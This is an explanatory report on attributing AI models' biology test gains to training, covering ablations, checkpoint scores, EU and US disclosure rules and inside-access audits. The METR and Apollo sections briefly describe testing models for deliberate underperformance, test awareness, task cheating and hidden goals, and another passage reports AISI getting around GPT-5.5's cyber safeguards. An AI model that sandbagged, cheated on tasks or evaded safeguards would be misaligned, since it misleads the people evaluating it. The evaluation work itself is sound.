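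Experiments can detect biology training in OLMo, a series of models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes the training data as well as the weights. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that traces a model's output back to matching text among trillions of training tokens. If OLMo answered a biology question in the words of a particular paper, the tool could find that paper.

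OLMoTrace looks for exact wording, so it works poorly when a model paraphrases. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), it often failed to rank the true source first for code passages longer than 15 tokens after researchers renamed the variables. A good answer to a troubleshooting question will usually be in the model's own words and may combine facts from many papers.

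A match also doesn't prove that the model needed the document, since the same fact may appear in hundreds of others. *Bergson*, the software described earlier, addresses this by estimating each text's influence, but it also needs the training data.

### Open models as a testing ground

Ai2 also publishes checkpoints from throughout training. The 1-billion-weight version of OLMo 2 has 267, according to *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026). OLMo 3's training has three documented stages: pretraining, a shorter stage called midtraining, and training on long documents. Researchers could give each checkpoint the same biology tests and see whether scores rose gradually or jumped when the mix of data changed.

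Nobody appears to have published a study that tracks biology scores across OLMo's training stages and links the changes to the biology text in each. Ai2 may have run such tests internally while choosing its data. *Dolma* (2024), which introduced the three-trillion-token collection behind the first OLMo models, reports only a final score on SciQ, a school science test. OLMo-1B scored 88.1%, and a Pythia model trained on little more than a tenth as much text scored 86.0%. SciQ may be too easy to show the effect of the extra text, or Pythia may have benefited from the many biomedical papers in its training data. A useful series of biology scores would need harder questions that small models can still sometimes answer.

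*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applied the same reinforcement learning in mathematics to successive OLMo 3 checkpoints. Some runs rewarded correct answers and others gave rewards at random. Random rewards can't teach a model which answers are right, so any improvement from them must draw on something the model could already do. Neither kind of reward helped at the first checkpoint tested, and random rewards began to help only later, during midtraining. The same experiment with harmless biology questions could show at which stage of training a model acquires skills that it doesn't yet display. It would need many repetitions, because results at the same checkpoint varied between runs.

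With checkpoints, a real ablation also takes much less compute. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists OLMo 3 checkpoints up to step 1,413,814 in pretraining but only step 47,600 in midtraining, about 3% as many steps. To measure the effect of adding biology during midtraining, researchers could start from the last pretraining checkpoint and run midtraining twice, with and without its biology text.

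The results might not apply to other models. *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) tracked a measure of how models internally represent test questions. The measure fell during OLMo 3's training and rose during the training of Apertus, another fully open model, although the two sets of checkpoints covered different kinds of training stages. Frontier models differ from these two far more than the two differ from each other, both in size and in the amount of reinforcement learning.

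Open models may be most useful for checking the methods. Researchers could train copies of one OLMo checkpoint, some with no added biology text, some with a little and some with a lot. A second team, without knowing which copy was which, would then try to rank them by the amount of biology text added, using equal practice, format changes and residuals. If the team failed, there would be little reason to trust the same methods on GPT or Claude.

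| Method | Access needed | Cause it can detect | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same questions in two formats | Queries | Practice with the test's format | Some formats are harder for other reasons |
| Equal practice before testing | Fine-tuning or open weights | Earlier practice on similar questions | Too little practice, or practice in the wrong format |
| Unpublished questions | Queries | Leaked questions | New questions may be easier or harder |
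| Rewritten questions | Queries | Memorised wording | Rewriting may change the difficulty |
| Canary strings | Queries | The test file in the training data | People copy questions without the code |
| Membership inference | Usually word probabilities | A particular text in the training data | Accuracy close to chance on large models |
| Tracing answers to documents | Training data | Documents with matching wording | Paraphrase, and matches that had no effect |
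| Retraining from an open checkpoint | Weights, data and checkpoints | The effect of biology text on that model | Frontier models may respond differently |

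## Which disclosures would answer the question, and does any law require them?

A developer could answer most of the question with figures it probably already has and one modest experiment. No law in the European Union, California or New York requires it to publish this information, although a regulator receives some of it in confidence under a European code of practice.

### Six disclosures, ranked

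The table ranks six disclosures by how well they separate general training, scientific reinforcement learning and biology-specific training.

| Rank | Disclosure | What it could rule out | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ablation of biology data on a smaller model | That the data has a large effect at that size, or none | The effect at full size |
| 2 | Biology and non-biology scores at successive checkpoints | Any stage that left the biology score unchanged | Why the score rose within a stage |
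| 3 | Number of reinforcement-learning tasks in each field | Direct practice on biology tasks, if there were none | How much the tasks raised the score |
| 4 | Amount and share of biology data at each stage | Extra biology data, if the amount didn't grow | How much the data raised the score |
| 5 | Elicitation settings and refusals | Longer reasoning, better tools or fewer refusals | Which kind of training mattered |
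| 6 | Overlap between training data and tests | Leaked questions | Practice on similar questions |

Elicitation settings rank fifth because they don't distinguish one kind of training from another, but outsiders should ask for them sooner than that ranking suggests, because they take almost no effort to publish and the other figures are hard to interpret without them. A system card should give the reasoning budget, tools, number of attempts and number of refusals beside every biology score.

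The ablation ranks first because it is the only one of the six that measures how biology data affects a score. Its weakness is that the result can depend on the size of the model. When Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of their protein models, the smallest model lost almost no performance, while the largest lost a great deal. A developer that published a single ablation on a small model could truthfully report a negligible effect and still mislead readers about its flagship model. Ablations at three sizes would at least show whether the effect grew with model size.

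A list of reinforcement-learning tasks by field would help to separate general scientific training from biology-specific training. If a developer had increased its physics and chemistry tasks tenfold and left its biology tasks unchanged, new biology practice could hardly explain a jump in biology scores. The list has to give numbers as well as percentages, because a developer with 10 million tasks could include 150,000 biology questions, as many as Hsu and colleagues used, and report biology's share as 1.5%. The list should also give each field's share of the training computation, because a developer can use a small set of tasks many times.

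Even a list with no biology tasks would not rule out biology-specific training. The model's pretraining data may have included more biology, or the model may have been trained on synthetic data written by an earlier model that was itself trained on biology tasks.

Biology's share of the training text is evidence about the developer's choices, while the amount of biology text is evidence about the effect on the score. Suppose a developer goes from 10 trillion tokens, 4% of them biology, to 20 trillion tokens, 3% of them biology. The share has fallen, which suggests that nobody favoured biology, but the amount has grown from 400 billion tokens to 600 billion. By the earlier sketch of ten points per tenfold increase, the extra text would add 1.8 points.

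### An invented checkpoint ladder

Suppose a developer trains a model in three stages and publishes its scores after each. All the scores in this example are invented.

| Checkpoint | Biology test (%) | Law and history test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 31 | 40 |
| After general reinforcement learning | 38 | 48 |
| After biology tasks | 47 | 50 |

The biology score rose by seven points in the second stage and nine in the third. The score on the law and history test rose by two points in the third stage, while the model practised biology, presumably because it was still getting better at reasoning or at answering test questions. If that sort of improvement raises both scores equally, about seven of the nine points were specific to biology. Comparing subjects works better here than it does between finished models, because the developer knows that the last stage contained only biology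 tasks.

How many of the 16 points gained since pretraining are credited to the biology tasks depends on the order of the stages. The tasks added nine points when they came after general reinforcement learning. Suppose the developer also tries running them first, and the biology score goes from 31 to 36 after the biology tasks, a gain of five points, and then to 47 after general reinforcement learning.

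| Order of stages | Gain from general reinforcement learning | Gain from biology tasks |
|---|---|---|
| General first | 7 | 9 |
| Biology first | 11 | 5 |

A model might well learn less from biology tasks when they come first, because a model that reasons poorly will give few right answers for reinforcement learning to reward. The later general stage then gets the credit for making the biology usable. Changing the order may also change the final scores, as it did when Yang and colleagues reordered science and mathematics training.

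The developer can get the missing figure of 36 by running the biology stage once on the pretrained checkpoint. This takes much less compute than a full ablation because it doesn't repeat pretraining. The developer would then have all four scores for the two ingredients (31, 36, 38 and 47), and readers could choose the comparison that suits their purpose.

The ladder so far explains one model's score. The usual question is why a new model beats an old one, and answering it takes a ladder for each model.

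| | Old model | New model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score after pretraining | 27 | 31 | +4 |
| Gain from general reinforcement learning | 6 | 7 | +1 |
| Gain from biology tasks | 4 | 9 | +5 |
| Final score | 37 | 47 | +10 |

Half of the ten-point improvement appears in the biology stage. The developer may have written more biology tasks, or a stronger model may have learned more from the same ones. The list of tasks by field would show which is more likely, so outsiders would learn much more from both disclosures than from either alone.

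A real ladder would be harder to interpret. The score after pretraining already reflects whatever biology the model has read, so the four-point difference in the first row could come from scale or from extra biology text. A model fresh from pretraining may also fail to follow the test's instructions, which would exaggerate the next stage's contribution. The developer can reduce that problem by putting a few solved examples in the prompt. A developer that mixes mathematics, code and biology tasks in a single run has no separate stages to report.

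On a test with 156 questions, such as TroubleshootingBench, two equally skilled checkpoints could also differ by about eight points by chance, even if they tend to miss the same questions. That is as large as the score differences between successive checkpoints here, so the developer would probably have to pool results from several tests.

### A narrow request: train-test overlap

The best example of a workable request is in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared in October 2024. They ask any developer that publishes a score on a public test either to release its training data or to report how much of the test appears in that data. The developer only has to cover the tests it already reports, and it chooses how to measure the overlap. They compare reporting overlap to the way statisticians publish a confidence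 interval with a result.

Disclosing how many of a biology test's questions had leaked into the training data would show the most that leakage could have added to the score. If 5% had leaked, leakage could account for at most five percentage points, so at least 10 points of a 15-point rise would need another explanation.

Zhang and colleagues examined the flagship models of 30 developers. Nine developers met their standard, four by releasing their training data and five by publishing an analysis or a description of how they had filtered out test questions. Anthropic published no analysis for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Gemini 1.5 Pro failed because Google gave too little detail about the method. The researchers then contacted the developers that had failed and got new information about three models, though the paper is inconsistent about whether those three are among the nine.

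They also tried to get developers to use the same tests, tools and scripts, so that readers could compare results. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed some interest, but the plan stalled because developers had little incentive to take part. Neither the EU's template for public summaries nor California's training-data law, both discussed below, has since required overlap reporting.

A published figure can also give false reassurance. OpenAI's GPT-4 is one of the nine models that met the standard, but the paper's main example of a misleading claim is also about GPT-4. OpenAI had said the model's result on a set of programming problems was free of contamination. Others later found that it solved all ten of the pre-2021 problems they tried and none of the more recent ones.

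Developers usually check for leaked test questions by looking for matching strings, which misses paraphrases and can also flag harmless text. A standard phrase from law-school entrance exams, for instance, will match even if no question has leaked. Zhang and colleagues also warn that developers may not keep good internal records of what went into each stage of training. If so, some would struggle to count their biology tasks even if they wanted to.

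Overlap ranks last because a developer can train heavily on biology without using any test question. But the researchers say that they ultimately want to measure generalisation, and that the idea could extend to overlap in tasks or whole subjects. A developer reporting a score on the Virology Capabilities Test would then also report how much virology troubleshooting the model was trained on. Like the original request, this one would be workable because it covers only tests whose scores the developer has chosen to publish.

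### What the law requires

| Rule | Who receives the information | Detail about training | Would biology be visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | Everyone | Total size in three bands, large public datasets, main websites | Only through the names of datasets and websites |
| EU documentation form | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | About 200 words on the data's scope, plus its total size | Perhaps, as part of "science" |
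| EU model report | AI Office | High-level account of data and methods, and how they differ from the developer's other models | Test results yes, training data perhaps |
| California AB 2013 | Everyone | High-level summary under 12 headings | Only if the developer chooses |
| California SB 53 | Everyone, with some reports to the state | No breakdown of training data | As a risk, not as training |
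| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Everyone, with some reports to the state | No breakdown of training data | As a risk, not as training |

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to publish a summary of their training content. In its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the European Commission says the summary's main aim is to help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights. The template therefore focuses on the data's sources rather than its subject matter. Developers must cover every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning, but they can report the stages together and don't have to disclose the exact mix of data.

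A developer could invest heavily in biology data and disclose almost nothing about it in this template. If it licensed a publisher's entire archive of biology journals, it would tick one box for licensed data and another for text. Developers have to name a public dataset only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of that type they used. A developer whose public text datasets came to 4 trillion tokens could therefore leave a 100-billion-token biology collection unnamed. The Commission also makes clear, in the section on removing illegal content, that developers needn't describe how they select data to increase a model's capability.

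The most useful part for outsiders is probably the list of websites. Large developers must name the top 10% of the internet domains they collected from, ranked by the amount of content. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) came out in July and its summary for GPT-6 Astra in September, so outsiders can look for biology sites listed for only one of the two models. A difference could suggest that the biology training data changed but wouldn't measure the change, because a site can enter or leave the top 10% when the amount collected from other sites changes.

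The rules for modified models could have revealed more. When a developer trains an existing model further and publishes a separate summary for the new model, that summary needs to cover only the added data. A separate summary for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 would describe just the life-science data that OpenAI added to GPT-5.5. But the company states that its Astra summary applies to all later releases in the model's lifecycle. If OpenAI treats specialised versions as such releases, readers won't be able to tell the added data from the rest.

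The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, and it has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a correctly completed summary can leave out biology, so larger fines wouldn't make developers disclose it.

Regulators can learn more through the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that developers can sign to show they comply with the Act. Signatories document each model, and can do so on the code's *Model Documentation Form*. The form has a space of about 200 words for the scope of the data, with "healthcare, science, law" as examples of fields. It has another space for how and why the developer made its key training choices. A developer could mention biology in either space, or write only "science".

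The form also calls for the amount of data and computation to two significant figures. With these figures, the AI Office would know whether a new model had a larger training run, which outsiders often have to guess. But the AI Office has to request each item, state the purpose of the request and show that the item is strictly necessary for its work. Signatories keep the documents for ten years after a model's release, so officials could still compare models several generations later.

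For the most advanced models, the code adds a safety report that signatories send to the AI Office without being asked. They describe the model's training method and data and "how these differ from other models" they have released, which comes close to addressing why a new model outscored the old one. They must also supply every test result relevant to serious risks, explain how they elicited it, and compare scores across versions of the model. The report would include biology tests if the developer treats biological misuse as a serious risk.

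The AI Office should therefore receive roughly the fifth disclosure in the ranking, and perhaps hints of the third and fourth. But the description of training is only "high-level", and the comparison covers versions of the model rather than checkpoints during training. The provisions on describing the model and reporting its test results don't require an ablation.

California's AB 2013 took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to post a summary of their training datasets on their websites, according to the text in AGORA's archive of AI legislation (*California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, 2024). The summary must cover the sources or owners of the data, its size in general ranges, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, and eight other matters. The legislature restated this part of the law in 2025 with the same list (AGORA, *California AB-1170, SEC. 35*, 2025). No item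 on the list requires developers to break the data down by subject or stage of training.

The law also defines training to include testing and validation, so even if a developer named a biology dataset in its summary, readers couldn't be sure that the model had learned from it. The developer might have used it only as a test. The summary could still be informative for a model sold for biology research, because developers must describe how their datasets serve the system's intended purpose, and that would be hard to do without mentioning biology.

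The first summaries were very general. The law firm Goodwin (2026) found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had identified specific datasets. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* describes the company's systems collectively and puts the size of their datasets at trillions of tokens. It mentions scientific discovery and medical research, but only as things the systems can help advance. A reader can't use this summary to compare the training data of GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

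California's SB 53 has been in force since January, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). It covers how the largest developers manage catastrophic risks, including biological weapons, and New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Such laws require a developer to publish its safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. The public may learn that a model has become more capable in biology and how the developer responded, without learning what training produced the capability.

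### Trade secrets

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block AB 2013 just before it took effect. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company as saying that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". This is a reasonable concern. A competitor that knew exactly how much of each kind of data had produced a strong model could save itself a lot of expensive experiments.

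The courts have not been receptive so far. A federal district court refused to suspend the law while the case continued, as IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reports. According to PPC Land, the court found xAI's claim that the state was taking its trade secrets too abstract. xAI appealed, and Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports that the appeal judges appeared sceptical at a hearing on 18 November. They cited earlier decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

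The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the institute's brief supporting the law, which argued that the law doesn't seem to place an undue burden on xAI. That is easier to argue for the high-level summary the law requires than for a breakdown by field and stage, so a win for California would not show that a law requiring the disclosures ranked above would survive a challenge.

Developers could protect most of their secrets by reporting broad categories. Suppose they had to place biology's share of the data in one of five bands: none, under 0.1%, 0.1–1%, 1–10% or over 10%. Competitors would learn little from the band, but sometimes other outsiders would learn little too. With the total amount of data unchanged, a developer could raise the share from 1.1% to 9% and stay in the same band, even though the logarithmic sketch predicts a gain of about nine points. A rise from 0.9%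 to 1.1% would change the band but add less than one point.

It would be better for a developer to report the change since its last model. It could state whether the amount of biology text used in training, and separately the number of biology tasks, had shrunk, stayed about the same, doubled or grown more than fivefold. This would help explain why the score rose, and it wouldn't reveal the amounts or the sources.

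The fact that a model was trained on biology can't be much of a secret, since OpenAI published it for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and Anthropic's head of life sciences reportedly described it for Claude Opus 4.6 at a conference. Developers have a stronger case for keeping the contents of the training tasks private than for keeping their existence private.

### The cost of ablations

A developer could help explain a flagship model's biology score by training smaller models with and without biology data. Training the flagship itself twice for this purpose would be extravagant. Pretraining computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of text, so a model with a tenth of each needs about 1% of the computation. The developer could train a pair of models at a tenth, a twentieth and a fortieth of the flagship's size, reducing the text in the same proportion. The six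 runs together would use about 2.6% of the computation of the main run.

If the main run cost $500 million, that would be about $13 million, plus staff time. But the developer may already have trained some of the models with biology data while planning the main run.

The bigger problem is that small models troubleshoot too poorly to show what biology data adds to that skill. For reinforcement learning, a developer can avoid part of this problem by starting from a checkpoint of the full-sized model and repeating only the last stage without its biology tasks. I think this experiment gives the most value for the money, at least for developers whose biology tasks come late in training.

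### The hazard of publishing the answer

Some findings would be dangerous to publish. If a developer removed its biology datasets one at a time and ranked them by their effect on virology scores, anyone who wanted to build a more hazardous model could use the ranking to choose training data. Even a result for a narrow sub-field could help them narrow their search.

Disclosing a single figure for all of biology carries far less risk. Anyone who can train a large model can already guess that biology data improves biology scores, and OpenAI has published the scores of a model it trained on such data. Developers could also measure the effect with harmless tests, such as asking a model to find the error in a routine laboratory procedure.

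But disclosures limited to broad categories and harmless tests would leave out what safety officials most want to know. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 seemed to improve at practical troubleshooting but not at virology, so gains on harmless tests are a poor guide to gains on dangerous ones. A single figure for the amount of biology text in training would also hide a shift from ecology to virology, and experiments by Roland and colleagues suggest that even a small amount of virology text matters.

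Developers could give the sensitive details to a regulator in confidence. The EU's AI Office already receives developers' safety reports without redactions, except those required by national security law. It could ask for a checkpoint ladder (scores at successive points in training) and a count of biology tasks in the same reports, without the developer revealing anything to competitors or criminals.

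The public would then depend on the AI Office to ask the right questions. Confidentiality rules limit what it can disclose, so a company could keep describing its model's biology skill as a by-product of general progress while officials held figures that suggested otherwise. The AI Office might be able to publish a general conclusion without the numbers behind it. Those numbers would come from the developer, and nobody could verify them without access to its training records.

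## What could an auditor with inside access establish?

An auditor who could read a developer's training records and test its saved checkpoints could find out whether a new model had more biology training than its predecessor, and estimate how much that training raised its scores. No outside evaluator appears to have done this yet. In late 2026 several evaluators gained some of this access at Anthropic and OpenAI, but most are using it to look for models that deceive or disobey their developers.

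### What outside testers usually receive

Developers usually give outside testers a model for a short time before release and tell them little about its training. SecureBio, for example, had about a week with GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company gave GPT-5's testers early checkpoints and selected test results. Biology testers tried the model with and without its safeguards, which helps them tell a refusal from ignorance but doesn't show where the model got its knowledge. OpenAI's testers sign confidentiality agreements, and the company reviews and approves what they publish.

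OpenAI went further with the internal version of gpt-oss that it trained to be as capable as possible in biology. Few outsiders could have afforded to repeat the training, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to examine it instead. Over several weeks, it shared the model's test answers and details of the training method with them, and their advice changed the final training process. This is the closest precedent for an audit of biology training, although OpenAI ran the experiment to estimate worst-case danger, not to explain a commercial model's score.

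The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also test models before release, but neither appears to have published a case in which a developer gave it access to training records. Even testing of the model itself can be incomplete. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI took six hours to find a way around GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, but couldn't properly test whether OpenAI's fix worked. AISI would at least have the skills for a biology audit, since its researchers helped run the filtering experiments by O'Brien and colleagues.

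### The assertions OpenAI gave METR

METR, a research non-profit that assesses whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, evaluated GPT-5 over three weeks in 2025. It also asked OpenAI for background information that tests alone couldn't supply. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) summarises six of the company's assertions. The second column below lists what an evaluator would need in order to check each one.

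| OpenAI's assertion about GPT-5 | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI did not artificially suppress relevant capabilities | Training records, and signs of deliberate failure in the model's reasoning |
| Training put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | The rewards used in training |
| The capabilities METR measured fit the trend in "effective training compute" | Computation figures for this model and earlier ones |
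| There is no particular reason to think the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than METR would assume | Reasoning traces and training records |
| OpenAI knows of no evidence that directly contradicts METR's core results | OpenAI's internal test results |
| OpenAI knows of no technique or tool that drastically improves performance | OpenAI's internal test results |

METR could check only parts of this list. It ran an automated monitor over GPT-5's reasoning in 789 attempts and found no clear evidence that the model was underperforming on purpose. When METR used a similar list for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later, it said it had assumed OpenAI's assertions were true and had not independently verified them. Outsiders can't study the full GPT-5 answers, because the public report leaves out some details and the exact wording, as Lucas Sato of METR wrote in an online discussion.

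According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers to its "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its test results weren't misleading. GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested, and METR thought a sufficiently capable model could have deliberately scored low. METR considered this unlikely, partly because OpenAI's answers gave no sign of the sudden jump in ability that such deception would require.

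The claim about computation is the most relevant to where a model's skills come from. If GPT-5's abilities fit the trend in training computation, general progress may be enough to explain them. But METR had measured software skills, not biology. Researchers also often use "effective" compute to mean computation adjusted for better methods, which can include better data. A developer could therefore add a lot of targeted data and still find its model on trend. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, which makes it even harder for outsiders to tell which kind of increase OpenAI meant.

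A checklist about biology training would take a developer very little effort to complete. An evaluator could ask the developer to confirm that the amount of biology text hadn't grown since the last model, that reinforcement learning included no biology tasks, and that no internal experiment had linked the gain to biology data. A developer that had already run an ablation would then have to disclose the result, decline to answer, or make a specific false statement.

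METR investigated AI companies in more depth in 2026, but it did not examine biology training. For its first Frontier Risk Report, according to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information such as how the companies used them. For its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received updated answers to a questionnaire from that project. It warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information.

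An evaluator with inside information can still disagree with a developer in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about how much AI was speeding up the company's research and found that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR objected, among other things, that Anthropic relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. An auditor could apply the same scrutiny to a developer's claim that a biology gain was a by-product of general progress.

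### Why queries are not enough

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least the ability to query the model. Queries provide direct evidence of how the model behaves and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that queries alone aren't enough for a rigorous audit.

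How much access an auditor needs depends on the question. An auditor can find out whether a model can diagnose a failed experiment by asking it to. But two models with very different training can give the same diagnosis, so more queries won't necessarily reveal why either is good at it. An auditor with fine-tuning access could give an old and a new commercial model the same extra training, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did with open-weight models. With the training records as well, the auditor could see what the new model had been trained on.

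Developers worry that auditors will leak their secrets. Auditors can reduce that risk by limiting who sees what. METR (2026), for example, assigns information to six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which restricts it to a small group inside the organisation. An auditor can also work on the developer's own computers, so that the data stays there.

### An audit of a biology gain, step by step

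Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, wants outsiders to carry out "training-run assessments" of frontier models. Assessors might examine intermediate checkpoints, fine-tuning data, reinforcement-learning tasks and their rewards, and the model's attempts at those tasks. Apollo mainly wants to catch models that secretly pursue their own goals, but an auditor could use the same materials to explain a biology score.

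Suppose a developer's old model scored 40% on a biology test and its new one scores 55% with the same settings and no refusals. The developer says the 15-point gain came from general progress.

For each model, the auditor would get a list of every training dataset and its size, and a list of reinforcement-learning tasks, grouped by field, with the number of attempts at each. If the biology entries hardly changed between the two models, the developer's explanation becomes more plausible. Before seeing any results, the auditor should write down what counts as biology and which comparisons will decide the finding. Otherwise, the auditor could easily choose the definition that gives the neatest answer.

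**Sample the data.** Developers' records of what they trained on can be wrong. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of Anthropic's training failed repeatedly, and that some test material leaked into the training data. The auditor would therefore draw documents at random and ask biologists to classify them. With a sample of 10,000, a true biology share of 3% would usually come out between 2.7% and 3.3%, which is precise enough to notice a rise to 4%. (The auditor would also have to weight documents by length, because one textbook can contain more text than a thousand web comments.)

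Rare subjects require much larger samples. If one document in 100,000 covers a subject, the auditor must sample about 300,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. A program could sort that many, but if it wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated documents, it would produce about 3,000 false alarms for every three real finds.

The auditor should sample the files that the training program read. Checking only the datasets on the developer's list can reveal that a collection labelled "general science" is mostly microbiology, but it can't reveal a dataset that the developer left off. The auditor would also sample the reinforcement-learning tasks, since a developer might label tasks about diagnosing failed experiments as "reasoning".

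The auditor would give each model's stored checkpoints the same biology tests, along with control tests in subjects such as law. The tests have to be large. With 156 questions per subject, the gains in biology and in the control subject would have to differ by about 11 percentage points to be distinguished from chance, even if successive checkpoints tend to miss the same questions. Detecting a five-point difference would take about 770 questions per subject.

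The auditor should also read some of the model's answers, because a score can depend heavily on what counts as success. METR estimated the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if cheating was allowed.

**The auditor could commission a small ablation.** If the records show that the developer added thousands of biology tasks to the last stage of training, the auditor could ask it to repeat that stage from the same checkpoint, replacing the biology tasks with tasks from other fields. The auditor, not the developer, should choose the replacement tasks and approve the settings, since a badly tuned comparison run would make the biology tasks look more valuable than they were.

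One comparison run isn't enough, because training results vary by chance. If repeated runs typically differ from their average by two points, the difference in score between one run with biology tasks and one without them has a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way. Running each version four times halves that margin. Neither margin includes the chance variation that comes from the choice of test questions.

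Suppose the new model scores 49% on average without the biology tasks, so the tasks added six points. The auditor could also have the developer add the same tasks to the old model's training. If the old model's score rises from 40% to 43%, the tasks added three points to that model. Reporting both results shows how much the tasks' effect depends on the rest of the model's training.

**Publish a graded finding.** The auditor could use four grades.

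| Finding | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Main cause | Biology training accounts for more than half the gain in every comparison |
| Contributing cause | Biology training clearly raised the score, but by less than half the gain in at least one comparison |
| No substantial effect found | The comparisons could have detected a five-point effect but did not |
| Undetermined | Records were missing or the comparisons were too imprecise |

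In the example, biology tasks would be a contributing cause, responsible for three to six of the 15 points, so the developer's explanation would be mostly right but incomplete. Without the separate grade for undetermined cases, developers could present a weak audit as proof that biology training had no effect. The published finding could leave out datasets and sensitive sub-fields, which the auditor could report to a regulator in confidence.

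### Proving which data a model was trained on

An auditor who samples a developer's files still has to trust that the developer trained the model on those files. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes solving this with "Proof-of-Training-Data", which is any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier that particular data produced a particular set of weights.

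One technique requires the developer to commit in advance to a random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training. This prevents the developer from searching afterwards for a seed that makes a false training record look right.

Another technique relies on a model's tendency to overfit temporarily to its most recent training data. A checkpoint saved soon after the model trained on some documents should predict them unusually well, and this advantage fades as training continues. If the developer's log lists a set of biology papers just before a checkpoint, but the checkpoint shows no such advantage on them, the log is probably false. This method is more likely to work for an auditor than the membership inference methods described earlier are for outsiders, because the auditor has checkpoints from the right moment and a log to compare them with.

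In experiments, the procedures caught many kinds of cheating, including every attack known from earlier research on proving that a developer had carried out a training run. They should work best against large omissions. A developer that hid a few hundred documents among trillions of tokens would be much harder to catch, but so few documents would usually have little effect on a broad biology score.

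Developers don't yet seem to use such proofs in outside audits. Accounts of the evaluations announced at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 mention access to data, computer systems and staff, but no proof of training data. So an auditor would probably have to rely on the developer's logs and look for inconsistencies among the logs, the checkpoints and what employees say.

### What could still defeat the audit

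Even with complete and honest records, an auditor might not be able to separate biology from general training data, because news sites, chemistry journals and medical forums all contain biology. The auditor could measure biology's share of the data under a narrow and a broad definition, but couldn't measure its effect on the full-size model without repeating pretraining. Training smaller models would give a rough estimate of that effect, at least for factual questions.

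Synthetic data makes the audit harder. Earlier OpenAI models generated some of GPT-6 Astra's training data, so if one of them had extensive biology training, an auditor who examined only Astra's tasks could miss the source of Astra's biology skill. The auditor would need to know which model wrote each document and examine that model's training too, which may have included text from an older model.

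An ablation wouldn't fully solve this. The developer could regenerate the synthetic data with a model that had no special biology training, but that model would probably differ from the original in other ways, so the experiment wouldn't isolate the effect of the biology training.

The finding can also remain open when the causes interact. If training on biology tasks adds two points to the old model's score and 12 to the new one's, more access won't settle which figure to use, because each measures the tasks' effect on a different model.

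An auditor also needs checkpoints from both models, and the developer may have deleted the older model's to save storage. The documents that developers keep under the European code of practice wouldn't replace missing checkpoints, because they only describe the model and an auditor needs the model itself to retest it.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Anthropic has come closer to doing so. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have offices, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.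 Training data isn't on that list, so METR may be able to examine it. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but it can't veto METR's findings.

SecureBio is also working with Anthropic, but has much less access. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. It has Anthropic's lowest tier of access, which is for narrow investigations.

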